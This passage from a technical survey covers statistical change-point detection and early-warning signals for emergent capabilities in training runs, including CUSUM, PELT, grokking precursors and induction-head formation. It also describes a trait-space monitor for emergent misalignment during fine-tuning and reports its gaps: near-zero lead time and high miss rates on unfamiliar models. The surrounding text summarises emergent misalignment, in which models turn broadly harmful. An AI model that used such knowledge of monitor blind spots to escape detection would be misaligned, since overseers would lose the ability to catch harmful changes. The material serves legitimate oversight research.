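The CUSUM estimate of the change point is the first checkpoint after the statistic was last at zero. In the invented run, the statistic was last at zero at checkpoint 6, so the estimate is checkpoint 7, which is correct. For a jump from 25% to 35% on 200 questions, a lucky score just before the change makes the estimate too early in about 6% of runs. An unlucky score just after the change makes it too late in about another 6%.

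Even a correct estimate only places the change between two tests. The developer can narrow that interval by testing any checkpoints saved within it.

Scores that trigger an alarm tend to be unusually high. After the jump to 35%, CUSUM raises its alarm at the first changed checkpoint in about a quarter of runs, usually because the model got at least 75 questions right. In those runs, the average score at that checkpoint is about 39%, which overstates the new level. Lucky scores before the change can make both the alarm and the estimated date earlier. A false alarm also has a "last zero", so it yields a date for a change that never happened. Retesting the saved checkpoints with new questions gives scores whose noise did not help trigger the alarm.

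### Dividing a finished series into segments

Once a run has ended, an analyst can look for the division into segments that best fits the whole series. Offline segmentation does this by minimizing

$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C(y_{t_k+1:t_{k+1}}) + \beta K$.

Here $K$ is the number of change points, each segment runs from checkpoint $t_k+1$ to $t_{k+1}$, and $C$ is the misfit within a segment. For changes in the mean, $C$ is usually the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. The penalty $\beta$ is added once for each change point. Without it, the best fit would put every checkpoint in its own segment, with no misfit.

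The eight scores in the invented run were 52, 47, 63, 49, 55, 51, 66 and 72 right answers. The best segmentation depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | New segments start at | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 392 | None | 571 |
| 65 to 392 | Checkpoint 7 | 179 |
| 18 to 65 | Checkpoints 3, 4 and 7 | 49 |

If the penalty is too low, the method treats the lucky score of 63 at checkpoint 3 as a separate segment. A common penalty is $2\sigma^2 \ln n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of checkpoints. For a guessing model, $\sigma^2$ is 37.5, so the penalty is about 156 and the method finds only the real change. If the developer underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the penalty falls to 56 and the method reports two false change points.

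With 154 checkpoints there are far too many segmentations to try one by one. An exact search instead builds up the lowest cost $F(t)$ for the first $t$ checkpoints:

$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\,[F(s) + C(y_{s+1:t}) + \beta]$, with $F(0) = -\beta$.

In 2012, Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published PELT (pruned exact linear time), an algorithm that speeds this up by discarding values of $s$. If $F(s) + C(y_{s+1:t})$ is already at least $F(t)$, then putting the last change after $s$ can never give a lower total cost than putting it after $t$, however the series continues. With a penalty of 100, PELT can discard a last change after checkpoint 1 as soon as it reaches checkpoint 3, because that option has a misfit of 128 and the best total cost is 112.5.

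PELT is exact only in the sense that it finds the true minimum of the chosen misfit plus penalty. It doesn't give the probability that the date is right or a range of other plausible dates.

### A probability for each possible date

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, returns a probability distribution over the time since the last change. For each possible time, the method predicts the next score from the scores since the change, then raises or lowers that time's probability according to how well it predicted the score. At every checkpoint it also moves a small share of the probability to a new change. It can run during training and handle several changes in one run.

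Shiryaev's rule covers the special case of a single change between two known levels. With the 1% prior used earlier, after checkpoint 8 of the invented run there is a 93% probability that the change happened at checkpoint 7, 4% that it happened at checkpoint 8, 1.5% that it happened at checkpoint 6, and about 1% that it has not happened yet.

If the analyst instead knows neither level and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely in advance, the method assigns about 90% probability to no change and only 7% to a change at checkpoint 7. A constant accuracy of 28% fits all eight scores fairly well, and the flat prior gives most of its weight to new levels far from the observed scores. A developer who knows the guessing rate should therefore build it into the prior.

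Stopping at an alarm doesn't distort the posterior probabilities of the possible change dates if the prior and the model of the scores are right. If either is wrong, a range with 95% posterior probability may contain the true date much less than 95% of the time.

### Dates for grammatical knowledge

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used change-point methods to find when a small language model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words, using one random seed. They tested it at irregularly spaced checkpoints up to step 30,800, closer together early in training. The test, BLiMP, has 67 categories of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule. They monitored the difference in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.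 Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability.

Their "CUSUM" is not the online rule described earlier. For each possible date $t$ in a series of $n$ checkpoints, it takes the average gap after $t$ and the average gap up to $t$, and it picks the date with the largest difference:

$\left|\frac{1}{n-t}\sum_{i>t} y_i - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\le t} y_i\right|$.

They also used ruptures, an open-source segmentation package, with a cost that responds to any change in the distribution. The two methods gave these average dates, in training steps:

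| Model's preference | Categories | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the "wh-islands" category of questions, CUSUM dated the change to step 350 and ruptures dated it to step 9,750. Neither method gave an interval for any date or a false-alarm rate. The CUSUM formula returns a date even for a flat, noisy curve. It also favors dates near the ends of the series, where one of the averages is noisy because it covers only a few checkpoints. Of the 67 CUSUM dates, 52 are at step 1,250 or earlier, or at step 20,000 or later.

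All 67 dates from the ruptures package fall on five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. By default the package considers only every fifth point in a series, which would produce this pattern. The clustering is therefore weak evidence for the team's conclusion that grammatical structure forms mainly by steps 5,000 to 7,000. The team did also see the statistics of the model's layers begin to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

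Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated the groups more clearly (p = 0.0006 for a difference between the groups' average dates). But they had grouped the categories by the early and late averages of the same curves, so part of the separation, such as late CUSUM dates for curves that change sign late, follows from how the groups were defined. The p-value also doesn't measure the error in any single date.

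### A change at step 256

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, applied PELT to an internal measurement of Pythia-410M. Rahbar trained a linear probe at each layer to read off a linguistic property, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across layers. The steepness of this curve, called the Ignition Index, is high if the property becomes readable abruptly from one layer to the next.

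Rahbar calculated the index at 19 checkpoints: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, roughly doubling up to 143,000. With a minimum segment of three checkpoints, PELT placed a change at step 256. The mean index was 39.57 before that step and 66.02 from it onward. Rahbar interprets this as an early phase of training, before induction heads form around step 2,000.

The analysis gives a single date and two means, but no interval or error rate for the date. The rise in the mean depends on one value, a peak near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artifact of curve fitting. The other nine checkpoints after the change have a mean index of about 40, almost the same as before it. Starting a new segment at step 256 reduces the total squared error by about 3,300, while the value at step 1,000 contributes about 60,000. From step 4,000 the index settled between 10 and 30, well below its starting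 level, before rising slightly at the last checkpoint.

PELT found no change in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, although that model's index ranged from 100 to 291 between steps 128 and 1,000 and was near zero from step 4,000 onward. The evidence for a lasting reorganization in the smaller model would be stronger if PELT still found the change without the suspect value and if the change appeared in repeated runs.

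### How the spacing of checkpoints creates a date

Even a smooth curve can produce a change point when the checkpoints are spaced logarithmically. Suppose a signal rises by five points from each of Rahbar's 19 checkpoints to the next. The number of steps roughly doubles each time, so the signal rises fastest at the start of training and then keeps slowing down, without any jump. Segmentation uses only the list of 19 values, which rises at a constant rate. The best single split is in the middle of the list, with the new segment starting at step 256 or step 512, and it removes 75% of the squared misfit.

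If the developer tests the same curve every 7,500 steps instead, the best split moves to step 45,000. The date comes from the testing schedule, even though the curve has no noise and the two segments have very different means. A split near the middle of the list therefore needs further checking. This example doesn't explain the result for Pythia-410M, because Rahbar's measurements did not follow such a smooth curve.

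A useful check is to compare the two-level fit with a straight-line fit in the logarithm of the step. In this example the line fits perfectly, so there is no reason to report a change point. Repeating the segmentation on a different selection of checkpoints also reveals the problem, because the estimated date of a real jump should stay within the same interval of steps.

### Confidence sets after an alarm

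Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a range of dates for the change that remains valid when the data end at an alarm. Their method works with any detector that the developer can run on simulated data. It tests, for each checkpoint up to the alarm, whether the change could have happened exactly there.

If the true change came later than candidate $t$, the scores from $t$ onward still look unchanged for a while. If it came earlier, the scores just before $t$ already look changed. With known distributions, and with $z_i$ as the log-likelihood ratio of checkpoint $i$ and $N$ as the alarm time, the evidence against $t$ is the larger of

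$\max_{j<t}\sum_{i=j}^{t-1} z_i$ and $\max_{t\le j\le N}\sum_{i=t}^{j} (-z_i)$.

The method keeps $t$ if this value is below $\ln[2/(\alpha r_t)]$. Here $r_t$ is the probability that the detector would raise no alarm before checkpoint $t$ if nothing changed, which the developer can estimate by simulation. For the resulting set $\mathcal{C}$ and the true change point $\tau$, Saha and Ramdas prove that

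$\mathbb{P}_\tau(\tau \in \mathcal{C} \mid N \ge \tau) \ge 1-\alpha$.

The coverage is conditional on the alarm being correct, meaning that it came no earlier than the change. After a false alarm the change is still in the future or never comes, so no set of past checkpoints can contain it. Saha and Ramdas prove that unconditional coverage of 95% is possible only if the detector has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm. A detector with a finite average run length can't meet this requirement.

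The factor $r_t$ accounts for conditioning on a correct alarm. Across all runs, the test rejects the true date with probability at most $\alpha r_\tau$. The alarm is correct in a share $r_\tau$ of runs, so the error rate among those runs is at most $\alpha$.

In the invented run, CUSUM's threshold of 1,000 makes $r_t$ at least 0.993 for every candidate. The evidence cutoffs are then about 3.0 for 90% confidence, 3.7 for 95% and 5.3 for 99%.

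| Candidate checkpoint | Evidence for an earlier change | Evidence for a later change | Confidence levels that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.53 | 6.40 | None |
| 6 | −2.24 | 4.16 | 99% |
| 7 | −4.16 | −3.03 | 90%, 95% and 99% |
| 8 | 3.03 | −5.91 | 95% and 99% |

Checkpoints 1 to 4 all have evidence of at least 9.9 against them, so none of the three sets includes them. The developer can report with 95% confidence that, if the alarm was correct, the first changed checkpoint was 7 or 8. Tests ran every 5,000 steps, so this places the change between steps 30,000 and 40,000. This range assumes independent answers and accuracies of 25% and 35%.

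Real ranges will often be wider. Saha and Ramdas simulated 500 series in which the mean rose by one standard deviation at observation 500. Their confidence sets, which had a coverage target of 90%, contained the true date in 94% of the correct detections. The sets included about 12 observations on average, and the average detection delay was 13 observations. Cutoffs tuned by simulation reduced the average size to about 9 observations, with 91% coverage.

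The method can also handle an unknown new level by replacing the likelihood ratios with e-processes. An unknown old level is harder, because the method needs a worst case, the possible baseline under which false alarms come soonest. For a detector of rising scores on a test where accuracy starts at 25% or less, that baseline is 25%. When Saha and Ramdas gave the method only ranges for both levels, the sets grew to between 15 and 25 observations.

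### Ranges without a model of the scores

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, date the change without specifying any distributions. They assume only that the scores on each side of the change are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the change came at checkpoint $t$, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores since $t$. A conformal p-value expresses this rank as a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.

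The method bets against each candidate by multiplying the factors

$1 + \lambda(p - 0.5)$, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

The method chooses each $\lambda$ before seeing the p-value $p$, so the bets are fair if the candidate is correct. If the candidate is too early, the scores after it mix the old level with the new one, so the ranks become predictable and the product of the bets grows. To rule out candidates that are too late, the method ranks the scores backward from just before the candidate to the start of the run. It rejects a candidate when either product exceeds $1/(\alpha r_t)$ at any point. The remaining candidates include the true date with probability at least $1-2\alpha$ if the alarm was correct.

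Existing distribution-free methods for finished series can't simply be applied when the alarm is raised. They assume a fixed number of observations, and selecting the series by its alarm time destroys the exchangeability they rely on.

Saha and Ramdas tested the method on a stream of handwritten digits that switched from 3s to 7s at image 400. The 90% confidence range for the change was images 395 to 400. When a fifth of the images on each side showed the other digit, the range widened to 396 to 407. In another test, the data switched from white to red wines at sample 400, and they calculated only the lower limit of the range, which was sample 387. They could therefore say with 90% confidence that the first 386 samples were white wine. A developer could use such a limit to choose a checkpoint from before the change and return to it.

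Both tests had about 400 observations before the change, far more than most training runs provide. Each bet multiplies the evidence by at most 1.5, and excluding a candidate at $\alpha$ = 5% requires a product above 20. Since $1.5^7$ is only about 17, this takes at least eight scores. In the invented run, no candidate from 2 to 8 has that many scores on either side, so the method would report the whole range from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 8. (It doesn't consider a change at the first checkpoint.)

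The developer can get more scores after the change by deciding in advance to continue testing for, say, ten checkpoints after any alarm. The guarantee still holds because it allows any stopping rule, but the "alarm time" in its condition becomes the time of the last extra test. To get more scores before the change, the developer has to test more often from the start. Neither step helps if the scores drift, as they did in most of the PolyPythias runs, because a slow decline also makes the ranks predictable and can lead the method to exclude the true date.

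## Signals that move before the capability does

To get notice of a capability before the test scores change, a developer has to monitor something else, such as the model's activations or the way its losses fluctuate. A precursor is a signal that changes before the capability shows in behavior. The lead time is the time from an alarm on that signal to the later emergence event:

$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{emergence}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$.

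If it is negative, the alarm came too late to warn anyone.

### Why a good ranking may give no warning

Researchers often argue that a signal is a precursor by showing that its timing correlates with the timing of emergence. Howe reports both the correlation and the lead time, because an alarm can correlate highly with emergence and still be useless. The table compares three invented alarm rules on four hypothetical runs that gain a capability at steps 5,000, 8,000, 11,000 and 14,000.

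| Rule | Alarm steps | Lead times | Correlation with emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 5,200; 8,200; 11,200; 14,200 | −200 in every run | 1.00 |
| Fixed | 1,000 in every run | 4,000 to 13,000 | Undefined |
| Useful | 4,000; 6,500; 9,500; 11,500 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 0.997 |

The late rule ranks the runs perfectly but never gives advance warning. Such rules are easy to find, because any signal that responds to the capability will follow emergence by a similar delay in each run. The fixed rule has the longest lead times, but it would raise the same alarm in a run where the capability never emerges. A lead time therefore means little without a false-alarm rate measured on such runs.

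### The parts of an induction circuit

Some capabilities need several parts, and one part can form before the rest. This is the clearest reason to expect a precursor. The standard example is induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, such as by predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the mechanism into steps.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now carries the information that B came before it.
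2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that followed a B. It finds C and copies it to the output.

The second step cannot work without the first. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), models with only one layer never formed induction heads. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a single layer was enough when the researchers built the previous-token step into the attention calculation. In the study's ordinary models, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

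Both parts are easy to measure. On ordinary text, a head's previous-token score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token just before the current one. On repeated text, its induction score is the share that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) points out that several heads of each kind may work together, so a developer should score every head instead of picking one in advance.

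The 2024 paper attributes the abrupt change to three interacting groups of computations. As with exact-match scores, success requires every part to work at once, so the parts can improve visibly while the behavior still looks poor. Howe uses one such part, the previous-token head, to forecast when induction heads will form.

The warning may come very early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined about ten checkpoints from each of three models with roughly a billion active parameters. Previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. In one model, OLMoE, the induction circuit already existed at the first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so those checkpoints can't show which part of the circuit formed first.

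Xu also measured how many independent directions each head's output used. In every sampled head from the final induction circuit, this number was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head qualified as an induction head. The lead time could therefore be zero. Xu chose the heads because they became induction heads, so the result doesn't show how often the signal rises in other heads. The heads present when the circuit formed also overlapped with the final set by only about a third.

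Lead times from one training recipe may not carry over to another. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens.

### Grokking and the order of gradient steps

Researchers have tested many other precursors on grokking, the sudden generalization that can come thousands of steps after a small network has memorized its training examples. The training loss is already low by then, so it does not help predict the change. Researchers usually induce grokking with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters toward zero at every step.

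Grokking takes little compute to reproduce, and the long interval between memorization and generalization leaves time for a precursor to appear. That interval also makes grokking an easy test to pass, because any signal that responds to memorization will have a long lead time, whether or not it is related to generalization.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal called the commutator defect. A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of examples. Starting from the same parameters, Xu takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two endpoints, $g_A$ and $g_B$ the starting gradients and $\eta$ the step size, the defect is

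$\mathcal{D} = \dfrac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}$.

On a loss surface without curvature, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Curvature makes the endpoints differ. At each measurement, Xu takes the median defect over five pairs of batches, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

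One of the tasks was SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained 13 small models at five learning rates and counted a run as grokking once test accuracy reached 98% on three consecutive tests. Twelve runs grokked, and 11 of them had a positive lead time. The other raised no alarm. The lead ranged from 44% to 97% of the time to grokking in individual runs, and from 53% to 97% when averaged by learning rate. In Dyck, a second task in which a model tracks how deeply brackets are nested, all 15 runs that grokked had a positive lead, from 17% to 98%.

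The size of the lead depends heavily on the definition of grokking. For three seeds of each task, Xu also gives the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%.

| Task and seed | Alarm | First test at 95% | 98% held for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
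| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the looser criterion, the average lead falls from 4,733 to 800 steps on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. All three Dyck alarms came at step 200, although the strict grokking steps ranged from 2,900 to 7,500, so at this learning rate the alarm step could not be used to predict which run would grok first.

Xu presents as further evidence a power law on SCAN, where the lead time grew as the grokking time to the power 1.18, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. This is almost no evidence that the defect does better than an alarm at a fixed step, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two will be closely related whenever alarms come early. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in all 11 runs would have given an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The correlation between the alarm and grokking steps, about 0.75 on logarithmic scales,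 is better evidence, though some of that correlation may come from the learning rate, which the developer already knows.

Such early alarms may partly reflect memorization. Gradients usually shrink as a model memorizes its training data, and smaller gradients can raise the defect. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size while the curvature stays the same, the formula's numerator falls by a factor of 10 and its denominator by a factor of 100, so the defect rises tenfold.

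Runs that never grok could show how often the alarm is false. Xu trained six controls without weight decay, none of which grokked, and reports no false positives. But Xu counted controls that grokked rather than controls in which the alarm went off, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in controls that never grokked. If the defect grew as much and also passed 20, the alarm would have gone off in those runs too.

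Xu's interventions give some evidence that curvature matters for grokking. On SCAN, adding noise at right angles to the gradient brought grokking forward to about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in unmodified runs. A single large push along the direction of the defect prevented grokking within the training budget. On modular arithmetic, neither change affected grokking. Suppressing part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. However, even a process that is necessary for a capability is a poor alarm if it also occurs in runs that never gain the capability.

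### Losses that fluctuate together

A new skill should affect many examples at once, so their losses may begin to move together before the average loss falls. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) look for this in the covariance of per-example losses. They choose a fixed set of examples, record each one's loss repeatedly over a window of training steps, and calculate how strongly each pair of losses varies together. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the resulting matrix measure how much of the fluctuation lies along each independent pattern. Their "spectral heat capacity" is the variance of these eigenvalues:

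$\mathrm{SHC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2$.

A companion measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active:

$\mathrm{PR} = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$.

Suppose there are four examples and each loss has a variance of 1.

| Correlation between losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
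| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The average loss can be the same in all three cases. The calculation needs only the losses on the chosen examples, so it takes little compute even for a large model.

The heat capacity also responds to changes unrelated to a new skill. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but the variance of every loss doubles, for example after an increase in the learning rate, the heat capacity rises from 0.75 to 3, the same value as for four perfectly correlated losses at the original variance. A steady fall in all the losses during the window would also produce one large eigenvalue. A developer can avoid the scale problem by using correlations instead of covariances, and can remove a linear trend before the calculation.

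Hennick and Corlouer report early signals in simple linear networks, grokking, induction-head formation and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in general. Researchers already knew how to produce all of these transitions, so the tests cannot establish how often the signal rises when no new capability follows. The signal also depends on the choice of examples, as Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge, because a skill that affects none of them does not change the matrix.

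### Critical slowing down

A theory from physics and ecology gives a more general reason to expect growing fluctuations. Picture a ball in a valley that small random pushes keep moving. If the valley gradually becomes flatter, the ball returns to the bottom more slowly and wanders further from it. This is critical slowing down. In its simplest form, the ball's distance from the bottom follows

$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$,

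where $k$ is the restoring force and the pushes $\varepsilon_t$ have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of $x$ is then $\sigma^2/[k(2-k)]$, and the correlation between neighboring steps is $1-k$.

| Restoring force $k$ | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Correlation between steps | Steps to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 | 69 |

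In a continuous transition, the restoring force falls to zero at the critical point, so the fluctuations grow beforehand. A discontinuous transition may have no such warning. The ball can sit in a steep valley while a deeper one exists elsewhere, and a rare series of pushes may carry it over the ridge. The first valley never has to become flatter. (Some abrupt transitions do give warning, because the old valley flattens until it disappears.)

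The argument applies to training only if the model stays near a stable state long enough for its fluctuations to settle while the restoring force weakens slowly, and if the random pushes stay roughly the same size. Training often violates both conditions, because the parameters keep moving toward lower loss and developers change the learning rate on a schedule. A falling learning rate can hide growing fluctuations, and a rising one can imitate them.

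To detect the slowing, the developer must also take frequent measurements in the direction in which the valley is flattening. Even if the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.99, the correlation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is only about 0.00004. Checkpoints saved that far apart would show no slowing, so the developer would have to record the signal during training.

The evidence from grokking doesn't settle whether these conditions hold. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes that the network passes briefly through a critical state if training produces the cascades of changes that physicists see in such systems. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) measures how much test accuracy varies when the researchers randomly switch off parts of the network. The variance peaks during grokking, which is too late for a warning. The peak could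 also arise without any critical state, because accuracy has less room to vary near 0% or 100% than in between.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, gives an account in which the instability comes long before the visible change. Yang fits a clustering model to the network's hidden states. The model has a precision $\beta$, which is higher when it expects tighter clusters. A single undivided cluster becomes unstable when $\beta$ exceeds

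$\beta_c = 1/\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))$,

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the hidden states $z$. In a grokking experiment, the network crossed this point within about 40 steps, but test accuracy did not move for thousands of steps.

Yang explains the plateau as a slow escape, driven by weight decay, from a state that is already unstable. Across six levels of weight decay, the escape time was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay made the escape take about 2.3 times as long. None of the three runs without weight decay escaped. If this account is right, any fluctuations that grow ahead of the critical point occur in the first 40 steps, and crossing that point doesn't determine whether or when the network will generalize.

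### The effective rank of representations

Other researchers monitor how many dimensions a model uses to represent a task. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, collected the final-layer activations for 200 examples of each task and calculated their singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the spread of the activations along independent directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank, a measure called RankMe, is

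$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$.

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one singular value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2.

Billa trained models of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight simple tasks at three levels of difficulty. The effective rank fell sharply for every task during the first 200 steps, reaching about 2 for modular arithmetic at every model size. The ability to do the harder tasks (addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication) emerged as the rank recovered.

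Billa tested whether a measure was a precursor by shifting the curve of its changes against the curve of changes in performance to find the best match. The measure counted as a precursor if the curves matched best when its changes came first, with a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative. For hard tasks, effective rank met this test in 100% of cases at the two smallest model sizes analyzed and in 75% at the next two. In the smallest model, Billa also compared effective rank with four other measures, combining easy and hard tasks.

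| Measure | Precursor rate | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of activations | 86% | about 1 second |
| Effective rank of the Fisher matrix, which describes per-example gradients | about 62% | about 85 seconds |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | about 50% | about 15 seconds |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 17% | about 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient, an estimate of the loss surface's complexity | 0% | about 11 seconds |

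The measure that needs the least compute did best. But the test needs the whole curve, including the part after emergence, so a developer couldn't use it as an alarm during a run. Two unrelated noisy curves may also match best when one is shifted earlier, so a rate of 50% may mean very little.

The capability eventually emerged in all 120 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, so there were no negative runs. Billa estimates that they amount to only about 40 independent observations. When easy tasks were included, the precursor rate for effective rank fell to 25% at the largest size analyzed, because larger models learned those tasks during the initial collapse.

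Effective rank was also poor at predicting which task would emerge next. When one task was easy and the other hard, its early values ordered the pair correctly 88% of the time, but a developer would already know that multiplication is harder than copying. Among pairs of easy tasks, the order was correct only 27% of the time. In the Pythia language models, effective rank lagged behind performance at 160 million parameters and gave mixed results at 410 million. Billa describes the work as an anatomy of emergence, not a prediction tool.

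### A monitor tested on new data

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests a monitor in a way that lets us measure both its errors and its lead time. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, then used the difference between the average activations to define a direction for that trait.

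At each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, the monitor averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each of seven directions. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used these seven measurements to estimate the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the estimate exceeded 6%, the same threshold that defined a dangerous checkpoint.

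The team trained the predictor on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 13 from each of 36 runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

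The monitor performed much less well on lead time. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first raised an alarm before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. The researchers therefore recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints need full testing, since it takes little compute.

All five false positives came before the crossing in runs that later became dangerous. A monitor can warn of danger in advance only by flagging a checkpoint that is still safe, and scoring each checkpoint by its current state counts every such flag as an error. With checkpoints 10 steps apart, the five early flags gave 50 steps of warning in total. If each late alarm was one checkpoint late, the four late runs subtract 40 steps. The remaining 10 steps, divided among 24 runs, give the reported mean of 0.4 steps.

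For a forecaster, a false alarm is a flag in a run that never becomes dangerous, and the monitor raised none in 12 such runs. The 2.0% rate combines 156 checkpoints from those runs, none of which were flagged, with 95 safe checkpoints from the dangerous runs, of which five (5.3%) were flagged. Even if the 12 runs were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22% per run at 95% confidence. The 12 runs also shared one dataset of number sequences, which changed the models relatively little.

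In a further experiment with harder negative runs, the team fine-tuned the same models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. In one model, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, which is good evidence that it responds to more than the amount of change.

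These error rates apply only to similar training. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, the unchanged monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed all of them. Recalibrating it with labeled runs of that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

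## Forecasting the time of emergence with an interval

An alarm on a precursor signals that a capability may be coming, but not when. A useful forecast gives a range of training steps and the probability that emergence will fall within it. Researchers have based such forecasts on three kinds of information. The first is the training configuration, such as the batch size, which is available before the run starts. The second is a dynamical law, which describes how a quantity such as the size of the parameters changes during training and needs at least one measurement from the run. The third is a precursor, which gives an estimate of the time only after its alarm has gone off.

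All three aim to predict the step at which a particular run gains a capability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead predict which future models will have the capability. They fine-tune weak models to estimate how low the pretraining loss must fall before a model beats chance on a task, in some cases using models trained with a quarter of the compute.

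### Dates from the training configuration

Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings largely determine when induction heads form. The batch size $B$ is the number of text sequences in each update, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. The team fitted an equation for the number of updates $U$ before the heads begin to form:

$U = \dfrac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$.

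With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35%. Model size had no significant effect in the 35 models used for the fit, which had 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the equation's accuracy because the number of tokens equals $U \times B \times C$, so the predicted and observed values both include the settings $B$ and $C$. In cross-validation, which is a better test, the team repeatedly fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Most of the $R^2$ values were between 0.8 and 0.9.

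Individual predictions can still be far off. For the Pythia models, which were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts that induction heads start to form near step 390. Howe measured five sets of Pythia checkpoints and found almost no sign of the heads at step 512, but they had formed by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000. The prediction is therefore at least 23% too early.

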